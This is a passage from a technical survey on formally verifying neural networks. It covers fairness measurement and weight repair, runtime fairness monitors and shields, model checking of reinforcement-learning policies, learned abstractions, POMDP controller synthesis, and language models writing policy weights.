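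Suppose instead that the network approves 60 per cent of people in both clusters. The neuron no longer predicts the decision, and the chain gives men and women the same approval rate, but the score is still 0.12. The formula uses the size of the difference between the groups in each cluster and ignores its direction, so effects that should cancel out are added together. A neuron can therefore score highly merely because it responds to gender, whether or not it affects the outcome.

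In the census network, the most sensitive item was an input feature, capital gain. The tool draws gender and capital gain independently, so men and women have the same true probability of falling into each band of capital gain, and any difference the formula finds between them should be sampling noise. The formula also cannot detect whether the network responds to capital gain differently for men and women, because it uses one probability of reaching the outcome for both groups.

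### Repairing the weights

The tool next adjusts the weights of the highest-scoring neurons using particle swarm optimisation. In this search method, each "particle" is a candidate set of weights. A particle at position x with velocity v moves according to

v ← ωv + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

where p is the best position this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, ω controls how much of the old velocity remains, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. The paper says that every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. With that starting point, all the terms are zero and no particle would ever move, so the program must contain some further step that the paper leaves out.

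The search tries to minimise

fitness = largest difference between groups + α · (1 − accuracy)

With α at 0.1, as in the main experiments, reducing the difference by one percentage point offsets a loss of up to ten points of accuracy. Each weight can take any value between zero and twice its original value. The search stops when the network meets the fairness requirement, after ten rounds in a row without improvement, or after 100 rounds in total.

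Sun and colleagues repaired the networks in the three checks where the difference was above 0.05, and also the census network for gender. They adjusted ten neurons in each feed-forward network and three of the eight memory cells in the recurrent one.

| Network and feature | Difference before | Difference after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 0.1683 | 0.1125 | 100% | 94.5% |
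| Census, race | 0.0588 | 0.0225 | 88.18% | 86.45% |
| Census, gender | 0.0313 | 0.0070 | 88.18% | 86.06% |
| Jigsaw, religion | 0.0756 | 0.0590 | 91.66% | 91.00% |

The difference fell in every case after the repair. Only the network for German Credit by age had failed at the threshold of 0.1, and it still exceeded the threshold after the repair while making 55 more errors per 1,000 people than before.

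The experiment also does not show that the sensitivity scores helped. The search measures unfairness directly and looks for weights that reduce it, so it might have done as well with ten randomly chosen neurons. Sun and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

The differences measured after repair are probably too low, because the search tries many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest measured unfairness. With about 2,850 traces, chance can easily change the measured difference between men and women by 0.02, so some candidates will look fairer than they are. Measuring the final network on newly generated people would remove this bias. For the three networks that use tabular data, the search measures fairness on artificial people and accuracy on real ones, so the effect of the repair on fairness for real people is unknown.

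### Later repair methods

Two of the same researchers later found a different way to choose neurons. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduce CARE, which keeps the 2021 fairness check and the particle swarm but drops the chain's sensitivity formula. CARE instead calculates a neuron's average causal effect:

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

The "do" notation means that the tool sets the value of neuron x and measures how the output y changes, instead of observing the values x happens to take. In the earlier example, a neuron that responds to gender but does not influence the decision would have an effect of zero. CARE ranks all hidden neurons by this effect and adjusts the top 10 per cent. It improved fairness by an average of 62 per cent on its fairness tasks.

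CARE's running example is again a census network, but the difference between men and women is 1.30 per cent, compared with 3.13 per cent in 2021. The network may have been retrained, but two samples of 2,850 people could easily differ this much by chance. The example uses a threshold of 1 per cent, which the paper calls probably too strict for real applications. A sample of that size could not show whether the network's true difference was above or below the threshold.

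*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, presents SHARPEN, which replaces the swarm as well. The group argues that particle swarms often struggle when the best value of one weight depends on the values of others. SHARPEN uses a search method that learns these dependencies as it runs, and it chooses neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to the faulty output. On a score that combines fairness with accuracy, it beat the best competing method by up to 11.82 per cent. That method was IDNN, not CARE, and it freezes the outputs of faulty neurons instead of searching for new weights.

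## Can fairness be checked while a system is in use?

A fairness check before deployment covers one version of a system and one population of applicants, and both can change. Suppose a lender's network approves 80 per cent of applicants with high incomes and 30 per cent of those with low incomes, in both groups. While half of each group's applicants have high incomes, both groups have an approval rate of 55 per cent, and the network passes a check that allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. If an advertising campaign then attracts poorer applicants from group 2, so that only 20 per cent of that group's applicants have high incomes, the group's approval rate falls to 40 per cent. The gap is now 15 points, which exceeds the limit, although nobody has changed the network. The lender may also retrain the network, or the network's decisions may influence who applies next.

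A runtime monitor is a program that reads a working system's decisions one at a time and updates an estimate of its fairness. It doesn't need a model of the population, because its sample is the people who actually apply.

### Fairness as arithmetic on a Markov chain

In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues model a decision-maker and its applicants as a single Markov chain. The monitor's designer knows the chain's states but not its transition probabilities. For each applicant in their lending example, the chain moves from a start state to the applicant's group, then to "approved" or "refused". After an approval, it moves to "repaid" or "defaulted".

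The user writes the property as an arithmetic expression over the transition probabilities. Henzinger and colleagues call this a probabilistic specification expression. If v(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j, demographic parity is the requirement that this expression be close to zero:

v(group 1, approved) − v(group 2, approved)

The ratio form divides the two probabilities instead. The language can compare two unknown probabilities, which a single PCTL formula cannot do, but it has no temporal operators. In the first loan example, where applications can return to review, the probability of eventual approval is v(review, approved) / (1 − v(review, review)). This expression is not allowed in the language, which permits division only by single probabilities and their products. An auditor can avoid the problem by recording only each applicant's final decision. The monitor then compares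 two observed approval rates without model checking.

Equality of opportunity is harder to monitor, because refused applicants have no repayment record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who would repay gets a loan is

(approval rate × repayment rate among approved applicants) / (repayment rate in the whole group)

The monitor estimates the numerator from the decisions, but the user must supply the denominator for each group. For the standard loans in the earlier table, the correct denominators are 0.75 and 0.6, and the ratio is 0.75 for both groups. If the user entered 0.65 instead of 0.6, the monitor would report a false gap of about 0.06, and more data would only narrow the interval around this wrong value.

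### One update by hand

Suppose the monitor has seen 400 applicants from each group, of whom the lender approved 250 in group 1 and 200 in group 2. The monitor matches the applicants in pairs, one from each group. A pair scores 1 if only the group 1 applicant got a loan, −1 if only the group 2 applicant did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 50/400 = 0.125. Scores have a range of 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an error for n pairs of

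ε = √( 2² · ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05 this is 0.136, and the monitor outputs the interval from −0.011 to 0.261. Two more applicants then arrive:

1. The lender approves an applicant from group 1. That group's count rises to 251 approvals out of 401, but the output stays the same until someone from group 2 completes the pair.
2. The lender refuses an applicant from group 2, whose count becomes 200 out of 401. The new pair scores 1.
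3. The estimate becomes (400 × 0.125 + 1) / 401 = 0.127. The error falls very slightly, and the new interval runs from −0.008 to 0.263.

If many group 1 applicants arrive in a row, the monitor stores only how many there were and how many got a loan. It later draws outcomes at random from these counts to form pairs, so it never has to store a growing list.

Once one group is about one and a half times as large as the other, pairing is less accurate than computing a separate interval for each probability and then combining them, as an earlier method by Albarghouthi and Vinitsky does. With 3,600 applicants from group 1 and 400 from group 2, pairing gives an error of 0.136, while two separate Hoeffding intervals give 0.099. Henzinger and colleagues write that their method is always at least as accurate as the earlier one, which is true for groups of equal size but not in this example.

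### Starting from a prior

The monitor in this example is frequentist, meaning that it assumes fixed transition probabilities and uses only the data. Henzinger and colleagues also built a Bayesian monitor, for which the user supplies a prior, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities. The monitor updates the prior after each event and outputs the mean of the result. Chebyshev's inequality gives an error bound of √(variance/δ).

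A uniform prior has the same effect on the estimate as Laplace smoothing with β = 1. After the 401 pairs above, the estimate is again 0.127, with an error of 0.155. If the lender instead chooses a prior worth 1,000 imaginary approvals and 1,000 imaginary refusals in each group, the same decisions give an estimate of 0.021 and an interval from −0.043 to 0.086, which excludes the gap of 0.127 in the actual decisions. A good prior makes the monitor converge faster, but a regulator and a lender in dispute would have no reason to accept each other's priors.

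### Speed and precision

Henzinger and colleagues tested both monitors on hand-written simulated chains rather than trained networks. In one experiment, on college admissions, qualified students may spend money on tuition to reach the entrance mark, and the "social burden" is the average amount they spend.

| Simulated process | Property | Frequentist, time per event | Bayesian, time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
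| Biased lender | Demographic parity | 13.0 µs | 29.3 µs |
| Fair lender | Equality of opportunity | 21.6 µs | 31.0 µs |
| College | Social burden | 53.8 µs | 184.6 µs |

These times were measured on a 2017 laptop, so computing time is not an obstacle. The frequentist intervals were centred on the true values, while some Bayesian intervals missed them, depending on the prior.

Precision is a greater constraint than speed. According to the error formula, 10,000 complete observations give an error of 0.027 for demographic parity and 0.041 for equality of opportunity, with the repayment rates of 0.75 and 0.6. For social burden, the error is about 0.75 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 10. This error is larger than necessary because the algorithm, as printed, calculates the expression's range as if a student could spend all ten possible amounts at once, which gives a maximum of 55. With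 the real maximum of 10, the error would be 0.14.

### When the monitor cannot see the whole state

An outside auditor may see an applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extends monitoring to such cases. Hidden information can link decisions that look unrelated. If a bank lends less when its reserves are low, for example, each decision depends on many earlier ones, so Hoeffding's inequality for independent observations no longer applies.

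The monitor uses an inequality for dependent observations, which also requires that the chain has already settled into its long-run behaviour and does not move in a fixed cycle. The user must also know an upper limit on the chain's *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. The error grows with the square root of that limit.

In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the monitor for demographic parity took 47 microseconds per update on average. However, the best available limit on the mixing time was about 170,590 steps, and after 700 million steps the interval still ran from −1 to 1, which excluded no possible value. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations.

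The general inequality causes much of this difficulty. If every application starts from the same state, as in the simple version of the example, decisions within a group are independent even though the credit scores are hidden. By the pairing formula, 738 applicants from each group would then be enough. The general method is needed only when something hidden carries over from one applicant to the next, and then a tight limit on the mixing time matters a great deal. In a second test, with eight states, the researchers compared limits of 205 and 7.45 steps, and the smaller limit made the error about five times smaller.

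*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) brings the fully and partly observed cases into one framework and makes two additions. The 2023 intervals are valid at any single moment but not at all moments together, so the first addition replaces them with a confidence sequence for fully observed chains. For the 400 pairs of applicants, this widens the interval, raising the error from 0.136 to about 0.295. Anyone who intends to act on the first alarm needs the wider interval, but the experiments test only the narrower one.

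The second addition is that the 2025 definition measures the fairness of the run that the monitor observes. Suppose a system picks one of two coins with equal probability at the start and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 90 per cent of the time. The system is fair on average over many runs, but every run is heavily biased.

### What a monitor can miss

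Monitors of this type assume that the transition probabilities never change, although change is the main reason to monitor. Suppose a lender treats both groups equally for 10,000 pairs of applicants and then retrains its network, which creates a gap of 0.2. After another 1,000 pairs, the overall estimate is only 0.018, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.044. The monitor would need about 1,450 pairs after the retraining to exclude a gap of zero, while a monitor restarted then would need about 185. Restarting works only if someone reports the change. Henzinger and colleagues mention separate monitors for populations that change in response to decisions, but these do not provide intervals that hold at all times simultaneously.

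The decisions must also be independent in the way the chain assumes. If the 400 applications in each group came from 100 people who each applied four times and always got the same answer, there would be only 100 independent pairs. The correct error would then be 0.272, twice what the monitor reports.

The monitor needs a record of each applicant's group, and mistakes in these records make unfairness look smaller. If the groups are equally large and the lender's records put 10 per cent of each group's applicants in the wrong group, a true gap of 0.125 appears as 0.10.

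Even with perfect records, the monitor can detect unfairness only after it has caused harm. If the true gap is 0.125, the monitor needs about 470 pairs to rule out a gap of zero and about 11,800 to establish that the gap exceeds a limit of 0.1. By then the lender would have approved about 1,475 more people from group 1 than from group 2.

### From watching to correcting

A fairness shield sits between the system and the applicant and can reverse a decision before it takes effect. It controls the balance of the decisions actually made, which can become uneven by chance even if the system is fair. For example, if a website shows advertisements from two companies with equal probability, one company's share of the first 20 will fall outside 0.4 to 0.6 about 26 per cent of the time.

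Earlier shields switch abruptly between no intervention and full control. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) introduces a shield that intervenes with a probability that rises as the record becomes less fair. An "energy function" sets this probability, for example ζ(x) = 4(x − 0.5)², where x is one company's share so far. When a decision would increase the imbalance, this shield reverses it with probability 0.04 at a share of 0.6 and 0.64 at a share of 0.9.

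For two groups, x is the difference between their approval rates so far. In the running example, the system approves 0.625 of group 1 and 0.5 of group 2. To bring the difference to zero in the long run, the energy function must equal 0.125 / 1.125 = 1/9 at x = 0. The shield then refuses one in nine of the group 1 applicants the system approved, and approves one in nine of the group 2 applicants the system refused. Both groups end up with an approval rate of 0.556.

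Cano and colleagues prove that the difference converges to the chosen value with probability 1. They also bound the chance that the record leaves a wider "tolerated" range along the way. For the two advertisers, with a tolerated range from 0.4 to 0.6 and convergence to 0.5, the bound on the chance of being outside the range at a given moment falls below 5 per cent only after about 11,800 decisions. The bound on the chance of being outside it at any later moment falls below 5 per cent only after about 37,600. Their design algorithm can give tighter bounds because it computes exact probabilities for the early decisions and uses the general bound only for the rest.

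These results assume that the designer knows the system's approval rates. In the one-group setting, the shield can estimate an unknown but fixed rate and still converge. If the rate keeps changing, the guarantee is weaker, and with the energy function above, each advertiser's long-run share is certain only to stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

Cano and colleagues measure the shield's interference by counting the decisions it reverses. In the lending example, with groups of equal size, it reverses 6.25 per cent of all decisions. This figure doesn't show who is harmed by the reversals. The shield refuses some people whom the system had approved, choosing them by their group, the record so far and chance, so two identical applicants can receive different answers. It also has to use the protected feature to change decisions, which a lender may not be allowed to do.

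The main test used classifiers trained in three ways on three datasets: Adult Income, German Credit and COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending. Each dataset had two protected features, which gave 18 combinations. Each result covers 500 decisions. The energy shield had a tolerated difference of 0.15 and a long-run target of 0.075. Two earlier shields, StaticFair and Dynamic, had the same tolerated difference but no long-run target.

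| Shield | Mean difference at the end | Mean number of reversed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| StaticFair | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield finished with the smallest difference in 15 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were the three for gender on German Credit, where it reversed about one decision or fewer on average. One of these ended at 0.095, above the long-run target. Dynamic reversed a quarter as many decisions and kept the average difference within its given limit, so the energy shield's advantage depends on whether the user wants the stricter target. At 500 decisions, the proven bound on the probability of leaving the tolerated range is still above 1, so only the experiments support the results at this length. The comparison does not include the reversals' effect on accuracy.

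## Can the approach verify a network that acts inside a larger system?

When a network steers a vehicle or a robot, each action changes the situation the network faces next. To check a requirement such as "never crash", an auditor therefore has to account for how the environment responds as well as what the network does. Engineers usually train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and it plays the same role as the scheduler of an MDP.

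### A slippery grid

Suppose a robot has to cross three cells in a row: A, B and the goal. There is a hole below B, and walls block every other way out. The robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side, at right angles, with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Because the robot can choose any of four directions in each cell, this is an MDP.

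Fixing the network's choices turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Suppose the first network always chooses to move right. It eventually moves from A to B. From B, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8, falls into the hole with probability 0.1, and hits the upper wall and stays in B with probability 0.1. Its probability x of reaching the goal satisfies x = 0.8 + 0.1x, so x is about 0.889.

A second network moves right in A but up in B, where a wall blocks it until it slips sideways. From B it stays put with probability 0.8, slips back to A with probability 0.1 and slips into the goal with probability 0.1. It can never enter the hole, so it reaches the goal with probability 1, but this takes 12.5 steps on average. Runs of the first network last about 2.4 steps.

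Training may well produce the riskier network, because reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the average discounted reward from A is 0.69 for the first network and 0.39 for the second. With γ = 0.99, the second network does better, with 0.887 against 0.868. In both cases, a model checker computes a failure probability of 0.111 for the first network and 0 for the second, because the requirement it checks does not depend on the reward.

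For a larger MDP, the model checker can build the chain step by step, leaving out states that the policy never reaches. It runs the network on the starting state, adds the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers policies that choose at random, by including every action with a positive probability. If the chain is still too large to store, the auditor can sample it.

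### Sampling a network on a racetrack

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros et al., 2020) connects a trained network to a sampler for a known MDP. The sampler passes each state to the network and applies the action it returns. If that action is unavailable, the run enters a "stalled" state, so the fault counts against the network. The network can be a black box, but as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out, the method needs a formal, executable model of the task.

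The test case was Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the network picks one of nine changes to the car's velocity. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the change fails and the car keeps its old velocity. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For every cell of a map, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. They drew the results as a heat map.

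On the smallest of three maps, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the track, even though these were the networks with the highest rewards in training. The heat maps also showed faults that the training curve did not. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average reward rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always began training at the starting line found one route to the goal and never learned to drive on the other half of the ring. Starting each training run from a random cell fixed this.

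In a stress test, the researchers made the road more slippery by raising the probability that a velocity change fails from 0.2 to 0.5. They also used exhaustive model checking of the MDP to compute the best result any policy could achieve. The network matched this result only near the goal, so the slippery road alone did not explain its failures elsewhere. Sampling the network could not have separated the effect of the road from that of the network's own decisions.

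In later experiments they enlarged one map until the MDP had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per cell hardly changed, and the time per cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because the runs became longer. The quality of the network had more effect on the number of runs. Poor networks crash quickly and good ones nearly always succeed, so both need few runs, while a half-trained network gives mixed results and needs many. Sampling from every cell still takes a lot of computing time, and the whole scaling study took 158,377 processing hours.

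### Covering every starting point with boxes

A heat map with one estimate per cell works because the racetrack is a grid. The angle and speed of a real pole or vehicle vary continuously, so there are infinitely many starting points. Zarei and colleagues therefore sampled starting conditions from a distribution. This gives an average over starting points, which may hide one from which the system performs badly.

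*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) instead computes a bound that holds for every starting point in a region. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, needs the network's weights, exact equations for the environment, and the probability of each possible fault in carrying out an action. In the paper's experiments, the fault was a "sticky" action, where the machine carries out the same action twice with probability 0.2.

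MOSAIC represents the continuous states by boxes, such as "angle between 1 and 2 degrees, speed between 0 and 0.1". It builds a finite MDP from them as follows:

1. It adds a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly when the network chooses a given action. It then computes upper and lower limits on this output over the whole box. If both are negative, the network always chooses the action there, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise MOSAIC cuts the box in half and tries again.
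2. For each resulting part and each possible fault, it uses interval arithmetic to find a new box that contains every state the machine could reach in one step.
3. It treats the parts of a box as alternative choices in an MDP. PRISM always takes the worst one.

A real starting point lies in only one of the parts, so the worst choice is at least as bad as what really happens. The highest failure probability in the MDP is therefore an upper bound for every state in the starting box. MOSAIC also counts a box as a failure if any state in it is one, which can only raise the bound. When the bound for a starting box is too high, MOSAIC splits the box and recomputes the bound.

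Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, each controlled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. They bounded the probability of failure within seven steps. The pendulum's abstraction had up to about 160,000 states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart's abstraction had up to about 75,000 states, and the analysis took roughly 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region the bound was zero, which proves that no failure can occur within seven steps from those starting states.

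Seven steps is very short, given that training episodes lasted up to 1,000. With a single fault that either happens or does not at each step, one starting point has at most 2⁷ = 128 seven-step runs, which a program could list almost instantly. All the effort goes into covering infinitely many starting points. Each new box is also somewhat larger than the set of states it must contain, and this excess builds up from step to step. MOSAIC gives no lower bound, so a high figure may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the boxes are too coarse.

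MOSAIC handles only networks that always choose the same action in the same state. The follow-up method in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers policies that choose actions probabilistically. Such a policy may give an action different probabilities at different points in a box, so each transition in the abstraction has an interval of probabilities. The method also replaces plain boxes with more precise shapes and improves how it refines the abstraction.

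### When the environment is unknown

Engineers can often run a trained policy but have no equations for its environment. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) address this by learning a finite MDP from recorded runs. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses and then reconstructs data, to map each continuous state to one of finitely many codes. The same training produces the transition probabilities between codes and a simplified policy that chooses its action from the code alone. Tools such as PRISM can check the resulting model.

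The error measure builds on bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and if, for every action, they lead to equivalent states with equal probabilities. Exact equality is too much to ask of a learned model, so Delgrange and colleagues use a distance, the largest difference between two states in the value of any formula in a discounted logic. They cannot compute this distance directly in an unknown environment, but they prove that its average between real states and their codes is at most

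(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ)

L_R is the average error in the predicted reward. L_P is the average distance between the real probabilities of the next code and those in the learned model. With a finite set of codes, this distance is the largest difference between the real and learned probabilities of any set of next codes. Both averages are over the states that the simplified policy visits in the long run in the real environment. An engineer can estimate them from runs, with a PAC guarantee on the estimates.

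This bound also covers errors from merging states that behave differently, whereas the bounds that Bazille and colleagues proved for learned chains assume that the states are right. In the earlier example, the network's discrimination disappeared when all applicants passed through one coarse cluster, h. From h, the real next step is certain for each applicant, but the chain gives approval a probability of 0.5. The difference is 0.5 in one of every three steps, so L_P is 0.167 however much data the analyst collects. To measure L_P, the analyst must observe the full state, including the applicant's group.

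The bound becomes loose as γ approaches 1, because it divides by 1 − γ. Suppose a model of the slippery grid gives the probability of falling from B into the hole as 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the probability of staying in B as 0.15. If the robot always moves right and restarts one step after each run ends, it spends about a third of its time in B, so L_P is about 0.017. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.15 and the actual error in the discounted chance of success from B is 0.04. For γ = 0.99, the actual error is 0.05, but the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

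A low γ gives a tighter bound on a less useful quantity. The discounted value is the probability of success if each run could also be cut off at every step with probability 1 − γ. For the robot that waits against the wall, the discounted value from A is 0.39 when γ is 0.9, although the robot is certain to reach the goal. Bazille and colleagues' bound had the same problem with slow chains.

The theory also assumes that states with the same code have the same labels, and that the environment keeps returning to the same long-run behaviour, which holds if every episode ends with a restart. The guarantee applies to the simplified policy, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to use that policy in place of the original network.

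The first version was hard to train because its autoencoder tended to give every state the same code, and preventing this took a separate training phase and many settings. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) changed the objective so that training directly reduces L_R and L_P. The new objective uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The new version produced simplified policies up to ten times faster, and its models were generally more accurate. The simplified policies matched the original networks' performance and sometimes exceeded it, which Delgrange and colleagues attribute to the removal of some fragile behaviour. They also checked time-to-failure properties on the learned models.

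As with other learned models, sampling is enough to answer a single question about a limited number of steps, and here it avoids the discount factor too. The learned model can also predict what would happen under a different choice of actions, but this is risky because its error has been measured only on states that the policy visited.

Delgrange (2026) acknowledges this problem in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*. Current estimates of abstraction error, he writes, are conservative and often static, since they assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. In his example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut, and the learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because forklifts never appeared there in the data. He proposes updating the error estimate as the robot gathers experience and marking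 rarely visited routes as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

### Learning a controller instead of a model

A robot may have a general model of how its environment works but be unable to see its exact position. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) describes this situation. The controller receives only observations, such as the colour of the current cell, and must choose its actions based on the observations so far. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a controller exists that stays safe with more than a given probability.

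*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling, automaton learning and model checking to search for such a controller. Its method, CPLUS, uses L\* to learn a finite-state controller. L\* sends histories to a planner called DESPOT, which samples possible futures and suggests the next action. The probabilistic model checker Storm then combines the learned controller with the POMDP to form an ordinary Markov chain and computes the probability of staying safe. If this is too low, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. CPLUS searches these for a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and L\* uses this disagreement to improve the controller.

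In the paper's main example, a robot starts at the left edge of a grid with four columns and three rows. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The robot must stay on safe cells with probability above 0.7.

- The planner first suggests moving right, and L\* generalises this into a controller that always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and the probability that the first four all succeed is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, more than twice the 0.3 that the requirement allows. Storm returns this run.
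- On the fourth move the planner would have gone up. L\* now builds a controller with four internal states that moves right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells. The three moves all succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the controller passes.

In this approach, the automaton is the controller that the robot will use, so a pass is final as long as the POMDP is correct. In black-box checking, the automaton may still differ from the system after a pass. Poor advice from the planner can't invalidate a pass here, so a trained network could take the planner's place. CPLUS may fail or run forever, but it is certain to finish if the planner's own policy is safe enough and needs only finite memory.

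Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with Storm's own method for POMDPs and with Paynt, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size. On 20 random grids with up to 400 cells, CPLUS reached a safety threshold of 0.2 on every grid but a threshold of 0.5 on only 8. Paynt reached the lower threshold on all 20 grids and the higher one on 19, usually in about a hundredth of a second, because a controller with a single internal state was enough. Storm's method found no useful policy on any grid.

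On 15 other problems, the tools ranked differently. CPLUS solved four of the five that Paynt could not, including a corridor that required a controller with 53 internal states. But Storm's own method reached the required probability on all 15, often in a second or less. So in these comparisons, every problem type that CPLUS could solve was also solvable with one of the older tools. The advantage of CPLUS is that it handled both kinds of problem and returned a fixed controller that takes little computation to run. Like other methods based on L\*, it slows down as the number of different observations grows.

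### Letting a language model write the weights

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has a language model write the weights of a small policy network, without training the network. This is possible because simple rules translate exactly into weights. A common type of neuron computes relu(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule "there are at least four units of fuel" can then be written as relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4), which, for a whole number of units, is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't.

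The language model receives the environment as PRISM code, a PCTL requirement and the shape of the network. It writes the weights and lists the action the network should take in some states, so that a program can catch simple mistakes. In an optional second step, it corrects the network's actions that are not optimal. Storm then computes the exact probability that the network meets the requirement. If this probability is too low, the language model receives it with a sample of the network's decisions and tries again.

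Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote networks for three environments. One was Frozen Lake, a larger and more slippery version of the grid above. In the others, a taxi had to carry passengers without running out of fuel, and a trader had to increase a starting sum tenfold. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability on the first attempt, before any feedback. Storm can compute an optimal policy for each of these environments by itself, so the experiments test whether a language model can write a network's weights, but not whether it could solve a control problem that existing tools cannot.

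Model checking was more useful when the task changed. Gross took the six networks written for a taxi with two jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. He also added a requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger when it has fewer than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. Correcting it state by state raised that share to 98.4 per cent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm brought the probability back to 1.

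The share of correct actions gives every state equal weight, even though hundreds of errors in states the taxi never enters do no harm and one error on its usual route can make every run fail. A high score on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a network will act correctly over many steps.

The largest environment had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two layers of 32 neurons. Network size limits this method because the language model has to write out every weight. In 40 of 95 answers, the weights had the wrong shape, nearly always because a matrix had a few rows too many or too few.

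### When a network supplies the probabilities

In medicine and engineering, a trained predictor often sets the transition probabilities of a Markov chain instead of choosing actions. A hospital might use a patient's age and test results to predict the yearly risk of moving from "stable" to "ill". Analysts usually simulate such chains for sample patients. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) instead computes the exact best and worst results over a whole group, such as all patients over 60.

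Suppose a machine fails each month with probability f and retires safely with probability r. Its chance v of ever failing satisfies

v = f + (1 − f − r) · v

This equation is linear when the probabilities are fixed. If a predictor computes f and r from the machine's features, then f, r and v are all unknown, and the equation contains products of unknowns. The problem then becomes a bilinear program, a type of optimisation problem that is hard to solve in general.

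An interval model would avoid the difficulty by letting f and r vary independently, but it would ignore any connection between them. If each can lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.02, the model's chance of failure ranges from 0.33 to 0.67. But if the predictor always gives them the same value, because heavy use raises both, the chance of failure is exactly 0.5 for every machine. The method of Maaz and Chan keeps this connection because it optimises over the features, not the probabilities.

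The algorithm first finds the highest and lowest outputs of the predictor, turns these into limits on the transition probabilities and on v, and tightens the limits before it solves the full problem. This made it up to 100 times faster than leading general-purpose solvers. It works for linear models, decision trees and neural networks built from ReLU neurons. If a predictor ends in a logistic function, as most risk scores do, that function has to be approximated with straight segments. The result also depends on the predictor being accurate. If a predictor gives a monthly failure risk of 1 per cent and the true risk is 3 per cent, the computed worst case will be too low.

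### What each method needs

| Method | What must be known | State space | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Statistical Model Checking | An executable MDP; the network can be a black box | Almost 150 million states, sampled and never stored | Estimate for one starting state, with a bounded chance of error |
| MOSAIC | The weights, the equations of the environment and the fault probabilities | Continuous, with up to about 225,000 boxes for seven steps | Certain upper bound for every starting point in a region |
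| Variational and Wasserstein abstractions | Nothing about the environment beyond recorded runs and their labels | Continuous, reduced to a finite set of codes | PAC bound on the average error, for discounted properties of a simplified policy |
| CPLUS | The full POMDP | About 400 states | Exact for the controller it returns, but it may return none |
| Weight-space programming | The full MDP | 16,496 states | Exact probability for the finished network |
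| Markov processes with learned parameters | The structure of the chain and the predictor's weights | A finite chain with continuous input features | Exact best and worst case over a set of inputs, apart from any approximation of the predictor |

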